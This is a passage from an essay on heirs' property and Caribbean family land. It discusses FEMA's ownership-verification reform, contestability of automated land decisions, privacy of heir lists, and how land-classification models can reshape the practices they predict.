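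These effects are large for a change in paperwork, but not all of them concern heirs' property. More than half of the people in the June figures were renters, and FEMA did not report how many of the owners were heirs. Fiona struck Puerto Rico, where self-declaration was already possible, so other parts of the reform probably explain much of the gain there. The totals also do not show whether fraud increased.

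Axios' *FEMA ends policy that denied disaster aid to thousands of Black families* (2021) made the change sound more complete than it was. Berko and Cohen (2026), in *Fractured and Forgotten*, examined several disasters between 2022 and 2025 and found that FEMA was still rejecting homeowners because it could not verify ownership. The median rate of these rejections was about 6.7%, and it reached 10.36% after Hurricane Francine in Louisiana. These rates do not show that the problem had grown since Dreier and Tran found a rate of 2%, because the two analyses covered different disasters and may have counted different applicants.

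Paperwork may be part of the reason. As of August 2025, FEMA had published no template for the heirs' declaration, so legal advocates were writing their own. The advocates reported that heirs did not know what to send, were refused at first and then had to appeal. A death certificate can be hard to produce when a storm has destroyed the house where the family kept its papers.

FEMA's change also did not bind other authorities. The federal housing department, HUD, pays for longer-term rebuilding through states and local governments, which have set their own rules. Georgia gave applicants a year to bring the whole title into their own names. New York required a recorded deed after Hurricane Sandy. In 2025 HUD told governments that ask for proof of ownership to accept alternatives to title, but Berko and Cohen considered it too early to know how those governments would respond.

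After Hurricane Ida, several Louisiana parishes warned that every co-owner might have to sign before anyone cleared debris from private land. Berko and Cohen argue that requiring everyone's consent protects an absent heir from an unlikely harm, since a repair preserves the value of her interest and a ruin may be demolished. They accept that the requirement makes more sense for a sale or a mortgage.

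That distinction would suit the invented family too. The agency could let any resident approve an emergency repair. For a new house, it could ask all five residents and notify the relatives abroad. For a sale, it could require everyone's agreement. It would not need a single answer to "Who owns this parcel?" But the rule for new houses is a guess about what the family would accept, and another family might want absent relatives to have a say.

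### Who should control the categories?

FEMA widened its rule, but it still chose the words of the declaration. Some scholars doubt that any outside party can settle such categories. *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* (Yang, 2026) proposes that developers stop assuming there is one correct label that everyone could in principle find. In Yang's "democratic supervision", experts, developers and non-experts all contribute labels, each of which may be partly wrong, and the model learns from the whole set.

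For the invented parcel, a developer could keep the clerk's "tenants in common", the residents' "family land, and we decide" and the Bradford cousin's "family land, and they should ask me". This is better than a majority vote, which would discard the minority's labels. But the general claim goes too far for land. Whether the first holder has died is a fact, and a registrar would be wrong to treat it as one view among several. Yang tested the framework on marking bicycle lanes in street photographs, a task in which wrong labels don't put anyone's home at risk.

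Holders could have more control over the record without taking over the whole register. Lalloo describes a two-tier system in which the family holds a head title and each member holds a subordinate one, similar to a lease. The family keeps the power to transfer the land, and each member has a document to show officials. Botswana and Lesotho issue certificates that guarantee a holder's right to live on or farm customary land, and to pass that right on, without converting the land to freehold. Lalloo favours this kind of recognition for now, because a government that does not yet understand a family's rules can do less damage by issuing a certificate than by issuing a final title.

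Even with control over the record, people would need a way to challenge wrong answers from an agency's model. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving people enough information to demand that someone revoke a decision about them. They distinguish it from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. The European Union's data protection law includes a right to contest certain automated decisions.

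The old man in Alabama received letters that read "Ineligible — Ownership Not Verified". He could not tell what FEMA thought was wrong, so he had little to contest. A common remedy is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the result, such as an income $5,000 higher. For a land decision, it might be "You would have qualified if your name had been on the title". This is poor recourse for a family that does not want one name on the title. The explanation also does not reveal that the model had classified family land as sole ownership.

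Huang and Grote find that counterfactual explanations are often bad at exposing errors in the data. They suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. A resident could ask what would happen if the record listed all 27 heirs. But she could not ask about a right to return if the model had no input for it. In that case, she needs a person who can hear her evidence and override the output.

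### When the holders disagree

Giving control to "the family" doesn't settle who speaks for it. If a majority of the 27 decides, 14 relatives abroad could vote to sell the land even if the five who live there object. If only a majority of the residents is needed, three people, or 11% of the family, could bind everyone. A rule that let whoever is in possession correct the record would favor the sister who has locked the gate.

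Absent relatives are the hardest case. Berko and Cohen worry that consent rules put the hypothetical interests of distant co-owners ahead of those of the person living in a damaged house, and for urgent repairs in the United States they are probably right. But on Caribbean family land, one of the main purposes is to preserve absent relatives' right to come home. A developer who applied the American reform in Jamaica and recorded only occupants would help them get their roofs repaired, but could weaken the claims of relatives living in Bradford.

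Listing the absent relatives has its own dangers. Dreier and Tran describe developers who buy out a single heir and then force an auction of all the land, and distant relatives who learned from a phone call that they had a stake in some land and tried to sell it. A public list of 27 names and addresses would be very useful to such developers. It might also disclose births outside marriage or family quarrels. A safer design would publish only that the parcel is family land, and let relatives check and correct their own entries privately. The Bradford cousin could then confirm that she was on the list, but could not see whether someone had left out her brother. And once an AI developer has trained a model on the list, removing a name from the register does not remove its influence on the model.

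The state can also fairly object that an agency with one house to give has to choose between conflicting accounts of the family, and that a court has to decide whether a cousin may stay. But the state can make these decisions without reducing the record to a single category. The agency could keep the conflicting accounts, note which one it relied on, for what purpose and on what date, and let any relative appeal. The next agency would then find a record of a decision about the house, rather than an entry naming someone as its owner.

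Somebody still has to set the agency's cutoffs and decide how bad each kind of error is, for example that a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that such choices are political and belong to the people with a stake in them, not to technicians. They also advise comparing a model with what the organisation does now rather than with an ideal.

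### When the model changes the practice

Families may change how they hold land because of the model. De Unánue and Sobrino build on research into performative prediction, in which people act on a model's predictions and so change the outcomes it predicts. They take three degrees of this from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. In the weakest, people merely use the model. In a stronger form, using it changes what people do. In the strongest, which MacKenzie calls Barnesian, the world comes to resemble the model. The standard example is a formula for pricing options, which traders used so widely that market prices moved towards the prices it gave.

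A land model could make itself true in the same way. Suppose that in 30% of families one person decides alone, and that an agency prefers to deal with one person wherever its model expects to find one. Some families respond by putting one relative in charge. If the model predicts a share *p*, the share that results is:

0.3 + 0.5*p*

A model that starts with the correct prediction, 30%, produces a share of 45%. The developer retrains it on the new data and it predicts 45%, which produces 52.5%. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the share both settle at 60%, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Researchers call this performative stability. The model's predictions now match practice exactly, but half of that 60% exists because of the model.

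Other corrections go out of date. In the earlier example, 30 of the 36 parcels with three or more houses were family land, or 83%. If the agency offered extra help to these parcels, and 24 owners of other land built a small third house to qualify, the share would fall to 30 of 60, or 50%. This is plausible, since ten homes appeared in a Caribbean settlement over one weekend after officials visited. Families who put one name on a title to please an agency may also stop registering inheritances once the agency has gone, as heirs did in Saint Lucia.

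FEMA's rule could have such effects whether it accepts or refuses declarations. Accepting them makes a clear title less necessary, so fewer families may get one, and the register could become more out of date. Refusing them pushes families towards titles in a single name, and the register would then look more accurate because some heirs had lost their rights.

De Unánue and Sobrino recommend always training on earlier data and testing on later data. Developers often shuffle all the years together, which hides any change between them. Testing on later data would catch the owners who built a third house, because the model's accuracy would fall. But if families had changed how they hold property to match the model's predictions, its accuracy would rise, and the test would miss the problem. To detect this effect, an agency could introduce the model in some districts a few years before others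 and have researchers interview a sample of families in both groups. If one relative starts taking charge more often, but only in the districts where the agency uses the model, the model is probably part of the reason.
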